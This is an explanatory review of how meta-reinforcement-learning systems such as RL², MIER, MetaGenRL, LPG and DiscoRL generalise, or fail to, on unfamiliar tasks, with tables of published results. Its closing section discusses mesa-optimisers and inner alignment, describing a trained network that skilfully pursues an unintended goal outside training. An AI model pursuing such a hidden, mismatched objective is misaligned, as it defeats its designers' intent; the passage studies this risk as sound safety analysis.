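Uneven training can do lasting harm in reinforcement learning. *Connect the Dots* (2026), a paper on training language models as long-running agents, analyses a bandit with two contexts and two actions. The log-odds that the policy chooses action 1 in context *z* are

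$$(w_1 z_1 - w_2 z_2) + (b_1 - b_2).$$

The first bracket depends on the context, while the second is a fixed preference for one of the actions. The paper proves that a basic policy-gradient method learns to use the context if the training tasks are balanced enough. If one action is right too often, the policy learns a fixed preference for it and generalises poorly to other distributions. In the image experiments, by contrast, the repeated label assignment helped, possibly because no fixed answer could work on the thousands of other tasks, so the network still had to learn from examples.

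Including a task in meta-training doesn't ensure that the learner will be good at it. In *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Thomas and colleagues (2021) trained PEARL to control an ant-like robot at target velocities between −3 and 3 along each of two axes. All of these velocities were equally likely in training, yet PEARL fell further short of the best possible return at high velocities than at low ones.

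Their own method, AdMRL, deliberately trains on the tasks with the greatest shortfall. It learns a model of the environment and minimises its worst case:

$$\min_\phi \max_\psi \Big[\max_\theta \eta(\theta,\psi) - \eta(\hat\theta_{\phi,\psi},\psi)\Big]$$

Here φ stands for the model's parameters, ψ for the numbers that define a task's reward, and η(θ, ψ) for the real return of policy θ on that task. The policy θ̂<sub>φ,ψ</sub> is the one that performs best in the model. AdMRL alternates between three steps.

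1. It trains a policy for the current task entirely inside the model.
2. It tries that policy in the real environment, uses the data to correct the model, and improves the policy until it is nearly optimal.
3. It compares the two policies and changes ψ in the direction that increases the difference in their returns.

Lin and colleagues report that AdMRL had better worst-case performance than earlier meta-RL methods and generalised better to out-of-distribution tasks. But AdMRL receives the reward function of each test task, so it never has to discover the goal. The robot's physics also stays the same throughout. AdMRL's success shows that difficult tasks provide useful data for a model, but it is only weak evidence of how RL² would perform when it has to find the goal itself. DiAMetR provides better evidence about recurrent learners. Its adversarially chosen training distributions slowed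 the decline in performance outside the training range but did not prevent it.

An adversary can also choose only from the tasks it is given. In AdMRL, the designer must specify the whole family of reward functions in advance.

### Randomly generated worlds

DeepMind's 2023 Adaptive Agent was a major step in training such learners at scale. Hoppmann and Scholz treat it as the culmination of a line of memory-based learners that includes RL². They list several techniques behind it, including automated curriculum learning, which selects training tasks to suit the agent's progress, and distillation, which trains one network to imitate another. Much of the later work on learners with fixed weights is called in-context reinforcement learning.

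A large set of tasks may still contain little variety. In *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) argue that many task generators change only superficial features, such as textures, and not the underlying rules. Their generator, AnyMDP, randomises the transitions and rewards of small finite-state MDPs.

Purely random MDPs tend to be too easy, because an agent that acts at random soon reaches the good states. AnyMDP therefore ranks the states and keeps moves along the ranking short on average. Higher-ranked states are more valuable, but the chance of reaching them at random falls exponentially with rank. If each rank halved that chance, a random agent would visit a state ten ranks higher about a thousandth as often. The learner has to build on partial progress to reach the high-ranked states.

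Wang, Shao and colleagues trained a network called OmniRL on these tasks alone. Seven kinds of policy, including Q-learning and a short-sighted greedy one, generated the records of interaction. At every step of a record, OmniRL learned to predict the action an optimal policy would have chosen. Records were up to 512,000 steps long, and training covered 6 billion steps in all.

OmniRL could learn new tasks when it was meta-trained on at least 10,000 distinct ones, but with too few it only recognised tasks it already knew. This threshold is close to the 8,192 image tasks and 10,000 game levels in the other two studies, but the three studies used different networks, tasks and measures, and the threshold may differ elsewhere.

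Fresh MDPs from the generator lie inside the training distribution. Wang, Shao and colleagues make a stronger claim when they report that OmniRL also learned "entirely novel tasks" when it had enough experience of them. However, a generator this broad leaves fewer small discrete problems that differ much from anything in training. In effect, broad training widens the range of familiar tasks, but that range still has limits. *ICR-RL* (2025), which proposes a rival method, points out that OmniRL works only in discrete environments and depends on massive training on RL data.

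Language models in principle allow a stricter separation between training and test tasks. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes meta-training a model on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, then testing it on games outside the meta-training distribution that need different strategies, such as Mastermind and mazes. However, the model's original training data probably included text about Mastermind, so success at that game would not show that the model can learn a wholly unfamiliar task.

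### A hundred unfamiliar cars

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026) tested adaptation to cars unlike those used in training. They ranked about 500 cars in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7 by how unusual their specifications were, trained on the 80% most typical and tested on the rest. Their method, SPARC, trains two policies together, whereas an earlier method, RMA, trains them one after the other. One policy receives the car's specifications, and the other learns to infer the same information from the last 50 observations and actions. Only this second policy drives in the tests, with fixed weights.

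The table gives the percentage of cars with which each method completed a lap, averaged over three training runs.

| Information used in the test | Grand Valley, typical cars | Grand Valley, unusual cars | Nürburgring, typical cars | Nürburgring, unusual cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 100.0 | 95.2 | 95.9 | 81.9 |
| Recent history, standard training | 99.7 | 92.6 | 97.5 | 86.7 |
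| Recent history, RMA | 99.8 | 97.1 | 88.0 | 78.0 |
| Recent history, SPARC | 99.8 | 98.1 | 95.9 | 89.0 |
| True specifications | 100.0 | 90.9 | 99.3 | 89.6 |

Every method lost some performance on the unusual cars, and SPARC lost the least. Surprisingly, on Grand Valley, the policy that knew each car's true specifications completed fewer laps with unusual cars than the policy that saw only the current situation. On a third track, partly dirt, their completion rates were 85.3% and 100%, respectively. A likely explanation is that the better-informed policy had learned responses to typical specifications that did not extend to values outside the training range.

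Recent history could have the same effect. In another experiment, simulated robots faced winds over twice the training range. Access to recent history raised the half-cheetah's average return from 5,725 to 8,760 but lowered a two-legged walker's from 2,496 to 1,535. SPARC avoided this loss, averaging 10,018 on the half-cheetah and 2,528 on the walker. So how a learner trains to use its experience can matter as much as whether it has that experience.

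In a more controlled test, Grooten and colleagues varied one car's power and mass between 75% and 125% of normal in training, and between 50% and 150% in the tests. Outside the training range, SPARC completed 99.9% of laps. A policy without memory completed 98.8% and was only about 2% slower on average. Most of the success came from driving in a way that suits almost any version of the car, and adaptation added a little.

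SPARC also adapts to fewer kinds of change than RL² does. It infers how a car handles from a short stretch of driving, while the goal of the race stays the same. Its results therefore support varied training for unfamiliar physics, but they don't show whether it helps with unfamiliar rewards, which were the heart collector's problem.

### In-context learners against gradient-based ones

Researchers often test in-context RL in a dark room, a grid in which the agent knows its own position but can't see the goal. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out a weakness in the usual test. If the training goals are on the black squares of a chessboard and the test goals are on the white ones, every test goal is new, but the agent can reach it by interpolating between routes it already knows.

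Their own test requires extrapolation. The agent starts in the centre of the grid, and the chance that a goal or obstacle appears at distance *d* is proportional to

$$e^{-\alpha d}\ \text{in training}, \qquad e^{+\alpha d}\ \text{in the tests},$$

where α is a positive constant. On a 9 × 9 grid with α = 1 and no goal on the starting square, about 7% of training goals would lie on the outermost squares, against 78% of test goals. This is a large shift, but not a complete one. Every square has some probability in training, so under the strict definition used so far, a distant goal is rare rather than out of distribution.

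The agent gets a reward for reaching the goal and a cost of 1 each time it steps on one of, for instance, 25 hidden obstacles. A user sets a limit on the total cost per episode, between 1 and 10 in the grid tests. Moeini and colleagues compared four methods:

- SCARED, their own, is a fixed-weight learner meta-trained by RL to respect the limit.
- Safe algorithm distillation is a fixed-weight learner that imitates records of another algorithm's learning.
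- MAML with a penalty for costs updates its weights during the test.
- SafeMeta, a method designed for safe adaptation, also updates its weights.

In the plotted results, which average over 100 cost limits, SCARED's returns rose and its costs fell from episode to episode in the grid and in continuous versions with simulated robots. Safe algorithm distillation improved in the same way in the grid, but more slowly, and its costs did not fall in the continuous versions. MAML achieved neither high returns nor safe behaviour in any environment. On a separate set of running tasks, whose target speeds lay within the training range, SafeMeta earned higher returns but did not reduce its costs.

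SCARED, an in-context learner, clearly outperformed the gradient-based methods on shifted tasks, which agrees with Melo's result for RL² and MAML. But the test favoured SCARED in two ways. SCARED uses information from earlier episodes when it chooses an action, while the gradient-based methods do not. The reward was also sparse, and sparse rewards had already left MAML without a useful gradient in a navigation task. The result therefore doesn't show that gradient-based learners would do worse on shifted tasks with informative rewards and time for many updates.

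### Change within a lifetime

Even a very broad distribution may contain only tasks that stay the same for a whole lifetime. The learner then gets no training in discarding outdated evidence.

The two-task bandit from earlier shows how much this can hurt performance. Its ideal learner keeps a count *k* and pulls the arm that the count indicates is better. If arm 1 gives a reward 90% of the time and arm 2 does so 10% of the time, *k* is about 80 after 100 pulls. If the two rates then swap, the learner faces its other training task, which it would normally solve with a total regret of less than one reward. But *k* falls by only 0.8 per pull on average, so the learner needs about another 100 pulls to get back to zero and misses about 80 rewards in that time. The learner was trained on both tasks but not on a switch between them, and the more pulls it makes before the switch, the longer it takes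 to recover. After 1,000 pulls on the original task, recovery would take about 1,000 more.

In their July 2026 survey, Run and Ding recommend measuring how quickly an agent recovers after a shift and how much outdated records mislead it, because neither average return nor success on held-out tasks shows how it copes with change. Forgetting all old records is not a general solution, since an earlier situation may return and make them useful again. The right correction also depends on what changed. If the effects of the agent's actions have changed, for example, it has to revise what it knows about the environment rather than reinterpret its rewards.

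Varied training can include tasks that change within a lifetime, as Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues did with their drifting bandits. But the variety has to be of the relevant kind, and adding more fixed tasks does not expose the learner to change within a lifetime.

### The price of breadth

Generating the data for broad meta-training takes a lot of compute. *XLand-100b* presents a dataset for in-context RL that contains complete learning histories for nearly 30,000 tasks, with about 3.3 million steps per task. Producing it took 50,000 GPU hours, or more than five and a half years on a single GPU.

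A broader prior also gives each task less weight. This need not slow an ideal Bayesian learner much, because the evidence it needs grows only with the logarithm of the odds against the true task. In the earlier bandit example, it took about 45 pulls to overcome odds of a million to one, and it would take about 30 to overcome odds of ten thousand to one. A designer could therefore add many unlikely tasks with little loss of performance on the likely ones.

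Trained networks may not follow this ideal. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested transformers trained to choose good actions from records of bandit play. Such a network should behave like Thompson sampling if it is large enough and has unlimited training data. A Bayesian learner of this kind has to meet two conditions. It must choose in the same way after any two records that contain the same relevant information, such as the same results in a different order. Its current action probabilities must also equal the average of its own predicted future ones:

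$$\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a \mid D_{n+m}) \,\big|\, D_n\big] = \pi(a \mid D_n)$$

Here *D*<sub>n</sub> is the record after *n* pulls, and the learner's own predictions generate the next *m* results. If the learner expects future evidence to favour arm 1, it should already favour arm 1.

The networks consistently violated both conditions, even when they earned about as much as Thompson sampling. A statistical test can detect violations too small to matter in practice, so the Bayesian account may still be useful. But the violations mean that good performance on tasks like those in training doesn't guarantee that a network will weigh evidence correctly on a rare or unfamiliar task.

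The largest drawback of more varied meta-training may be slower adaptation, which takes away some of the speed that made meta-RL attractive. A learner could in principle recognise one of 10,000 known tasks in a few dozen steps. But an unfamiliar MDP with 64 states and 5 actions has 320 state-action pairs, and trying each pair ten times takes at least 3,200 steps. Wang, Shao and colleagues found that broader generalisation came with longer adaptation, and they recommend prioritising a learner's eventual performance over its performance after a few attempts.

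## Can the learner be built or adapted to fail less?

Training on more varied tasks widens the range a learner can handle but doesn't change its design. The other option is to let meta-training determine less of the learning algorithm, because parts written by people, such as gradient descent, can't specialise in the training tasks. Continued weight updates, RL³'s value estimates, SymLA's built-in symmetries and DiAMetR's hand-written choice among several learners all apply this idea to some extent.

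One further remedy adapts a model of the task and uses it to retrain the policy. Another meta-learns only the objective and leaves the agent to learn each task by gradient descent. Both did better on unfamiliar tasks than the fixed-weight learners in the same experiments. However, learned objectives can also overfit, and training an agent with one is slow.

### Adapting a model instead of a policy

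MAML's policy gradient needs a lot of fresh experience. Value-based algorithms need less because they can reuse old data, so Mendonca, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling*, first tried to combine one with MAML. They could not get the combination to work, even on the easiest tasks. Each update of the value estimates carries information about a reward back by only one time step, so an episode of 200 steps needs at least 200 updates. MAML is practical with only a few.

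Their alternative, MIER, uses MAML to adapt a model that predicts the next state and the reward. This is supervised learning, because every step the agent takes also supplies the right answer, and gradient steps had already extrapolated well in Finn and Levine's supervised experiments. The model has weights θ and a context *c*, a short list of numbers that describes the current task. On each task, MIER adapts the context by

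$$c_{\text{new}} = c - \alpha \nabla_c\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \hat{p}(s', r \mid s, a;\, \theta, c)\big]$$

where α is the step size and the expectation runs over the steps (*s*, *a*, *s*′, *r*) that the agent has just experienced. Meta-training chooses θ and the starting context so that a few such updates give good predictions. Meanwhile, an ordinary hand-designed algorithm, soft actor-critic, trains a policy that receives the state and the adapted context.

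Adapting the context is enough on a familiar task, but an unfamiliar task may produce a context unlike any the policy was trained on. The policy may therefore respond badly even if the model is accurate. MIER then continues as follows.

1. The agent collects 200 or 400 steps of experience on the new task, which is one or two episodes.
2. The model takes 10 or 20 gradient steps on its context and, in some settings, 100 more on all its weights.
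3. MIER goes back to the experience stored during meta-training. In each old state, the current policy picks an action, and the model predicts the next state and reward that would follow in the new task.
4. Soft actor-critic continues to train the policy on this relabelled experience, mixed with about one real step for every 20 relabelled ones.

If only the rewards differ between tasks, MIER keeps the old actions and next states and replaces just the rewards. The model never predicts more than one step ahead, so its errors don't build up over a long imagined episode.

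Mendonca and colleagues tested MIER on several shifts, with three training runs each. Half-cheetahs trained at target speeds of up to 1.5 metres per second had to run at 2.5 to 3, and MIER beat all the other methods. When the training speeds went up to 2.5, MIER only matched MQL, which reweights old experience instead of relabelling it. Ants trained to move in directions covering three quarters of a circle were tested on the remaining quarter, and MIER won by a wide margin.

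In another test, the researchers reversed the controls of three of the cheetah's six joints, always including the last, which had never been reversed in training. MIER did substantially better than PEARL and MAML even without relabelling, and relabelling improved it further. In a similar test on the ant, MIER without relabelling did no better than PEARL, so MIER's advantage there came from retraining the policy on relabelled data.

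MIER's returns still fell as speeds and directions moved further from the training range, though they stayed above those of PEARL and MAML. Mendonca and colleagues call the method consistent because gradient descent can keep improving the model on any task, but their settings didn't fully use this property. In the tests of direction and reversed joints, MIER updated only the context, a handful of numbers, so it could adapt only to tasks that the model's fixed weights could represent. Those results are therefore stronger evidence that a learned model can extrapolate well than that unlimited adaptation helps.

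MIER needs only one or two episodes of real experience, far less than the millions of frames that Xiong and colleagues gave to agents whose weights they updated. But it has to store the 1.5 or 2.5 million steps of experience from meta-training, and it needs computation to relabel them in batches of 100,000 and take 250 policy-training steps per batch. The new task must also have the same states and actions as the old ones, so relabelling can't help an agent in a body with more joints.

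Relabelling also can't supply information that the agent never collected. In the heart-and-trap world, a few bad hearts could teach the reward model that hearts now cost a point, and MIER could then correct every heart in its old data. But an agent that had collected only hearts would have no evidence that traps now give a reward. The retrained policy might well avoid both objects and earn nothing. That would be better than collecting hearts at a loss, but still not a solution to the new task. (Nobody ran this test. The speed and direction tasks are easier in this respect, because every step gives some information about the target.)

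### Learning only the objective

MIER trains the policy with a human-designed learning rule and meta-learns the knowledge used with that rule. With a learned objective, the rule is meta-learned instead, so the agent starts each task with random weights and no knowledge of the task.

Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Objectives*, built MetaGenRL on this principle. The objective is a loss function *L*<sub>η</sub>, a small network with weights η. It is hard to judge a loss function directly, since its effect appears only after an agent has trained with it. MetaGenRL gets a quick answer from a critic, a second network that estimates the long-run value *Q*(*s*, *a*) of each action in each state. A hand-written rule trains the critic. Meta-training then repeats two updates:

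$$\phi' = \phi - \nabla_\phi L_\eta, \qquad \eta \leftarrow \eta + \beta\, \nabla_\eta\, Q\big(s, \pi_{\phi'}(s)\big)$$

The first update changes the policy's weights φ to reduce the learned loss. The second uses the critic to estimate how good the changed policy's actions are, then adjusts the loss's parameters η so that the next policy update will be better (β is a step size). Twenty agents, spread over the training environments, share one loss function, so it has to work for all of them. To test the loss, the researchers freeze η and use it to train a new, randomly initialised agent for a million steps.

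The loss function processes an episode backwards so that it can credit an action with what happened afterwards. At each step it receives the reward, the action taken, the action that the current policy would take, the time and two value estimates. It doesn't receive the observations, and it averages over the parts of an action, so it works for bodies with any number of sensors and motors. It has only about 15,000 weights, compared with 384,000 for the policy and critic. It therefore has no obvious way to store the route to a particular goal.

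The test environments were the half-cheetah, Hopper (a one-legged hopping robot) and Lunar Lander (a spacecraft that has to land). These environments differ far more than two ranges of target speed do. The comparison included RL² and evolved policy gradients (EPG), which finds a loss function by trying random variations. The researchers padded RL²'s inputs with zeros where necessary. The table gives average returns.

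| Meta-training | Test | MetaGenRL | EPG | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah and Lunar Lander | Hopper (new) | 2,363 | 8 | 5 |
| Cheetah and Hopper | Lunar Lander (new) | 18 | −540 | −479 |
| Cheetah and Hopper | Cheetah (familiar) | 2,185 | −571 | 5,180 |
| Cheetah and Hopper | Hopper (familiar) | 2,439 | 20 | 289 |
| Cheetah and Lunar Lander | Lunar Lander (familiar) | 258 | −707 | 283 |

RL²'s overfitting is clearest on Lunar Lander, where it did slightly better than MetaGenRL when that environment was in its training set and far worse when it wasn't. The Hopper result is weaker evidence of overfitting, though it looks just as dramatic, because RL² did poorly there even after training on it. EPG, which meta-learns an objective as MetaGenRL does, failed almost everywhere, including on its training environments. It failed because a good loss was hard to find at all, even with up to a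 billion steps of experience, rather than because it overfitted.

MetaGenRL's agents also had a million steps to learn from scratch, while RL² was meant to adapt within a couple of episodes. Kirsch and colleagues report that RL²'s reward on Hopper stayed flat and low, so a longer test would probably not have improved its result.

### Learned objectives overfit too

MetaGenRL's results for other combinations of environments can show whether the loss functions had specialised. The first column of figures below averages the published results over all the training sets that included the test environment, and the second averages them over all those that did not. TD3 is an efficient hand-designed algorithm that trains its policy through a critic.

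| Test environment | In the training set | Not in the training set | PPO | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 2,652 | 3,820 | 1,455 | 8,315 |
| Hopper | 2,710 | 2,511 | 1,894 | 2,718 |
| Lunar Lander | 156 | −64 | 187 | 288 |

Leaving Hopper out of training barely hurt the learned loss functions' performance on it, and leaving out the cheetah improved their performance there. This suggests they had not memorised their training environments. They beat PPO on both Hopper and the cheetah. On Lunar Lander, though, every loss function that had not been trained there did worse than all the hand-designed algorithms in the comparison, including the simplest. A few of the runs got stuck early and pulled the averages down, so a learned loss can be unreliable even where it usually works.

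Loss functions meta-trained on four environments instead of two were hardly better on Hopper and worse on Lunar Lander. Kirsch and colleagues suggest that a loss function that doesn't receive the observations as input may be unable to distinguish the environments, or that the larger set needed different settings.

A learned objective can also overfit to agents at one stage of training, and then train unskilled agents poorly even on a familiar task. In Lunar Lander, the agents became competent early in meta-training, and from then on the loss function was mostly adjusting agents that could already land. With further meta-training, it became worse at training new agents. Kirsch and colleagues think it lost what it had learned about training beginners, and they propose stopping meta-training earlier or keeping some older policies in the population.

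The critic probably accounts for some of MetaGenRL's transfer. When the researchers removed its value estimates from the loss function's inputs, new agents made no meaningful progress. Much like RL³'s extra inputs, these estimates come from a hand-written rule that starts afresh on each task.

### From toy grids to the 2025 update rule

LPG leaves more to be learned. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, removed the hand-written value function. Besides its policy π, the agent outputs a vector *y*(*s*) of 30 numbers for each state, and nobody specifies what these should predict. A recurrent network reads a stretch of experience backwards and gives two targets, π̂ for the policy and ŷ for the vector. The agent then changes its weights φ in the direction

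$$\hat{\pi}\, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a \mid s) \;-\; \alpha_y \nabla_\phi D\big(y_\phi(s) \,\|\, \hat{y}\big)$$

where α<sub>y</sub> is a constant. A positive π̂ makes the action *a* more likely in state *s*, and a negative one makes it less likely. The second term moves the predictions towards their target. After meta-training, the predictions turned out to carry much the same information as a conventional value function, although nothing in the design required this.

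LPG was meta-trained on only three kinds of toy problem, mostly small grids, with five variants of each. It beat the hand-designed A2C on most of them. A version of LPG with an ordinary value function did much worse on these problems, so learning more of the algorithm improved the fit to the training environments. Oh and colleagues think the result suggests that LPG specialises in certain classes of environment, which they see as an advantage for anyone who cares about one class. The same rule could also train agents to play Atari games from images, at a level they call "non-trivial". RL² can't be transferred this way because its inputs and outputs are fixed.

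When LPG is used in a new environment, a person still has to choose the agent's learning rate, as they would for any hand-designed algorithm. During meta-training, a bandit algorithm picks it for each environment. The choice matters because the right size for an update depends on the learning rate, and a rule that suits a high learning rate in one environment may make updates that are too small in another.

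How well LPG transfers also depends on the number of tasks it is trained on. Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, meta-trained it on smaller and larger random sets of grid worlds and tested it on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Larger sets gave significantly better overall performance. A learned objective that doesn't take observations as input therefore still overfits to a small sample of tasks, as RL² does.

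Jackson and colleagues then changed how LPG's training levels are chosen. Their method, GROOVE, trains one agent with the learned rule and another with a hand-designed algorithm 𝒜 on the same level, and scores the level by

$$\text{regret} = V(\mathcal{A}) - V(\eta),$$

the difference between the two agents' final returns. It then replays the levels where the learned rule falls furthest behind. After meta-training on grid worlds alone, GROOVE significantly outperformed LPG on Atari. This remedy changes the tasks more than the learner, but it also uses the hand-designed algorithm to find where the learned one is weak. Each score requires training an agent to the end of its lifetime, so it is an expensive way to choose a level. Better software offset some of the cost. Meta-training took three hours on a single graphics processor, against 24 hours on a 16-core AI accelerator for the original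 version of LPG.

DiscoRL, a rule published in *Nature* in 2025, continues this line of work. Its project page, *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), describes a network that defines the loss for both the policy and a set of predictions without fixed meanings, as in LPG. The main change is scale. Disco57 was meta-trained on 57 Atari games instead of toy grids, and the developers then used it without further meta-training on ProcGen and the three-dimensional worlds of DMLab-30. A second version, Disco103, added those two collections to its training set. The developers tested both versions on Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), which neither had trained on.

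Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL matches or beats leading hand-designed algorithms on a number of these benchmarks, works for agents much larger than those in meta-training, and improves with more, and more varied, environments. This is the best evidence so far that a learned objective can be a general-purpose algorithm. The improvement with more environments fits the results for LPG, which also gained from larger task sets, better than those for MetaGenRL, which did not, perhaps because four environments are too few to show the effect. But discovery on this scale takes a lot of computation, with hundreds of agents running in parallel and special software to compute the meta-gradients. Atari games are also much more varied than grid worlds, so the unseen benchmarks may be closer to DiscoRL's training environments than Atari was to LPG's toy problems.

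The agent in all these systems starts with random weights, so it doesn't carry over a preference for hearts, or any other object, from meta-training. This may be why agents trained with Disco recovered when the sign of the reward was reversed. The main drawback is training time, because the objective carries no knowledge of the task and the agent has to learn even a familiar one from scratch.

### Comparing ways to find a learning rule

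MetaGenRL and LPG both represent the rule as a neural network. The rule could also be a formula or a few lines of code written by a language model, and a simpler rule might be less able to overfit. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of producing a rule.

- Black-box learning trains a network, by evolution strategies or by gradients.
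- Same-size distillation trains a second network of the same size to imitate the first. Imitation tends to smooth out irregularities, which can reduce overfitting.
- Smaller distillation does the same with layers half as wide.
- Symbolic distillation searches for a formula that imitates the network.
- In language-model proposal, o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, starts from a hand-designed algorithm and repeatedly suggests changes in code, given the results of its earlier suggestions.

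They applied these methods to four components of an RL algorithm. LPO replaces the term in PPO that discourages large policy changes. OPEN replaces the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, and receives 20 inputs, including the time spent in training and a measure of how inactive each unit is. The third component is a simpler optimiser that receives only the weight, its gradient and some averages of past gradients. The fourth is LPG.

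Each algorithm except LPG and the version of OPEN with memory was meta-trained both on a simulated ant and on four MinAtar games. The tests covered ten environments: the four MinAtar games, four simulated robots, CartPole and the survival game Craftax-Classic. LPG was instead meta-trained on grid worlds and tested on MinAtar.

| Learned part | Inputs | Familiar environments | Unfamiliar environments |
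|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | 7 | Language model's versions worst | Language model's versions best |
| Simple optimiser | 8 | Language model's versions best | Language model's versions best |
| OPEN, no memory | 20 | Language model and formulas fail | Slight gain from same-size distillation after MinAtar |
| OPEN, with memory | 20 | Black-box version does well | Language model's version best |
| LPG | 19 | Not compared | Gains from distillation, with wide uncertainty |

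LPO gives the clearest example of a trade-off. Let ρ be the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's, and *A* the action's advantage, which measures how much better it was than average. PPO's penalty is

$$\max\!\big(0,\; [\rho - \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)]\, A\big)$$

where "clip" limits ρ to the range given and ε is 0.2. After meta-training on the ant, the language model's best proposal was

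$$|A|\,\big(|\ln \rho| - \varepsilon\big)^2$$

whenever ln ρ is larger than ε in size and has the same sign as *A*, and zero otherwise. Both formulas leave small changes alone and penalise the policy for moving too far in a direction that looks good. If the policy doubles the probability of an action with an advantage of 1, PPO's penalty is 0.8 and the new one is about 0.24. The language model had found a variation on PPO, and it is unsurprising that it generalised about as broadly as one would expect of PPO. The black-box versions fitted their training environments better.

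The optimiser with memory showed the same pattern. Goldie and colleagues describe the black-box version as effective but overfitted, and the language model's version as simple and more general. The language model's version was very close to Adam, the standard hand-designed optimiser where the search started. In both cases, much of the improvement on unfamiliar environments came from staying close to an existing algorithm.

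The tests also favoured the language model's optimisers, which used a learning rate that the researchers had tuned separately for each environment, including the unfamiliar ones. For plain gradient descent, the tuned values ran from 0.00025 on CartPole to 1.17 on Space Invaders. The black-box optimisers had no learning rate to tune. Goldie and colleagues acknowledge that this tuning involved a small amount of evaluation on the test environments, so the comparison overstates how well the language model's code generalises by itself.

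Simplicity on its own did not prevent failure. The formula that symbolic distillation found for OPEN after training on the ant comes to roughly

$$\Delta w = -0.00041 - 0.00014\, c\, \xi$$

where Δ*w* is the change in a weight, ξ is random noise and *c* always lies between 0.76 and 1. The direction of the gradient doesn't appear in it, so the optimiser pushes every weight the same way, with some noise, whatever the agent has experienced. Two of the other formulas produced numerical errors on unfamiliar environments. Earlier researchers had suggested that symbolic rules should generalise better than networks, and these results don't support that.

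Distillation into a network of the same size was safer, often improving generalisation a little and rarely doing much harm. The exception was the optimiser with memory, where the network had to imitate behaviour over tens of thousands of steps after training on sequences of at most 100. Halving the number of layers was more likely to reduce performance and could improve it less.

Of the five methods, black-box learning uses the most environment interactions. Goldie and colleagues note that experiments of this kind can take thousands of months of computing on a single AI chip. Distillation needs no further interactions because it trains on artificial inputs, and the language model needs few because it tests tens of proposals rather than thousands. Training an agent with the resulting rule was still slow, taking 10 million steps on each MinAtar game and 30 million on each simulated robot.

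The compute required also limited the study. The researchers tested each rule with 16 random seeds per environment but ran meta-training only once for each, so a lucky or unlucky run could change the ranking. The language model's failure with OPEN's 20 inputs may be the result least likely to hold, because the model, o3-mini, dates from early 2025 and much stronger ones have appeared since.

The last table sets these remedies side by side.

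| Remedy | Fixed by hand | Tested shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIER | Gradient descent on the model, the policy's training algorithm | New speeds and directions, reversed joints | Above PEARL and MAML, but returns still fell with distance |
| MetaGenRL | Critic's training rule, gradient descent on the policy | Between cheetah, Hopper and Lunar Lander | Beat PPO on two of three, below it on Lunar Lander |
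| LPG | Form of the update, gradient descent | Toy problems to Atari | Agents learned, with a remaining gap on unseen environments |
| GROOVE | As LPG, plus a hand-designed rival to choose levels | Grid worlds to Atari | Better than LPG |
| DiscoRL | Gradient descent on the agent | Atari to ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban | Competitive or better on several benchmarks, by its developers' account |
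| Same-size distillation | Nothing beyond the original rule | Ant, MinAtar or grid worlds to other environments | Often a small gain, but poor for the optimiser with memory |
| Symbolic distillation | A set of allowed mathematical operations | Ant or MinAtar to other environments | Little or no gain, some outright failures |
| Language-model proposal | Starting algorithm, tuned settings | Ant or MinAtar to other environments | Best for three of four parts, failed on OPEN without memory |

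## What does this imply for the worry about misaligned inner optimisers?

The failures of learned reinforcement-learning algorithms outside their training tasks also matter to AI safety researchers, because a trained network might itself be an optimiser and might pursue a goal that nobody intended. Recurrent learners are the usual example of such a network, and their brittleness could count for or against the worry. Experiments show that a network can keep its skills while pursuing the wrong goal, but not that the brittle learners were optimisers in the sense the worry requires.

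### The argument

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the worry its standard form. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. If training produces a network that searches in this way, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective.

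Training selects the network for reward, but the network acts on its own objective, which needs to match the reward only on the training tasks. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching a door, and trains in mazes where the doors are the only red objects. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that learned to reach something red would navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

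Hubinger and colleagues expect varied tasks to favour such networks. In their model there are *N* kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has *P* bits of optimisation power to spend, and it costs *f*(*x*) to build a network that can do *x* bits of optimising itself on whatever task it meets. Training has to divide the remainder among all the tasks, so the total applied to each one is

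$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that *P* = 10,000 and *f*(*x*) = *x*². With 10 kinds of task, the best *x* is 5, out of a total of about 1,000 bits per task. With 100 kinds it is 50 out of 125, and with 200 kinds the network does all the optimising itself. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable simplifications. If it is roughly right, though, the varied meta-training that makes learners less brittle also makes inner optimisers more likely. The model gives little reason to expect one in the heart-and-trap world, where a single policy solved every training task.

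### Why RL² is the favourite example

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that RL² and the similar network of Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues came closer than any other machine learning research to producing a mesa-optimiser. In *What is inner alignment?*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike uses the set-up of RL² to define the problem, except that rewards exist during training but not at test time. Within a lifetime the network receives only observations, so to do well it has to learn which of them go with reward. This implicit reward function may be hard to inspect. By Leike's definition, the network is misaligned if its implicit reward function doesn't match the intended one on the test tasks.

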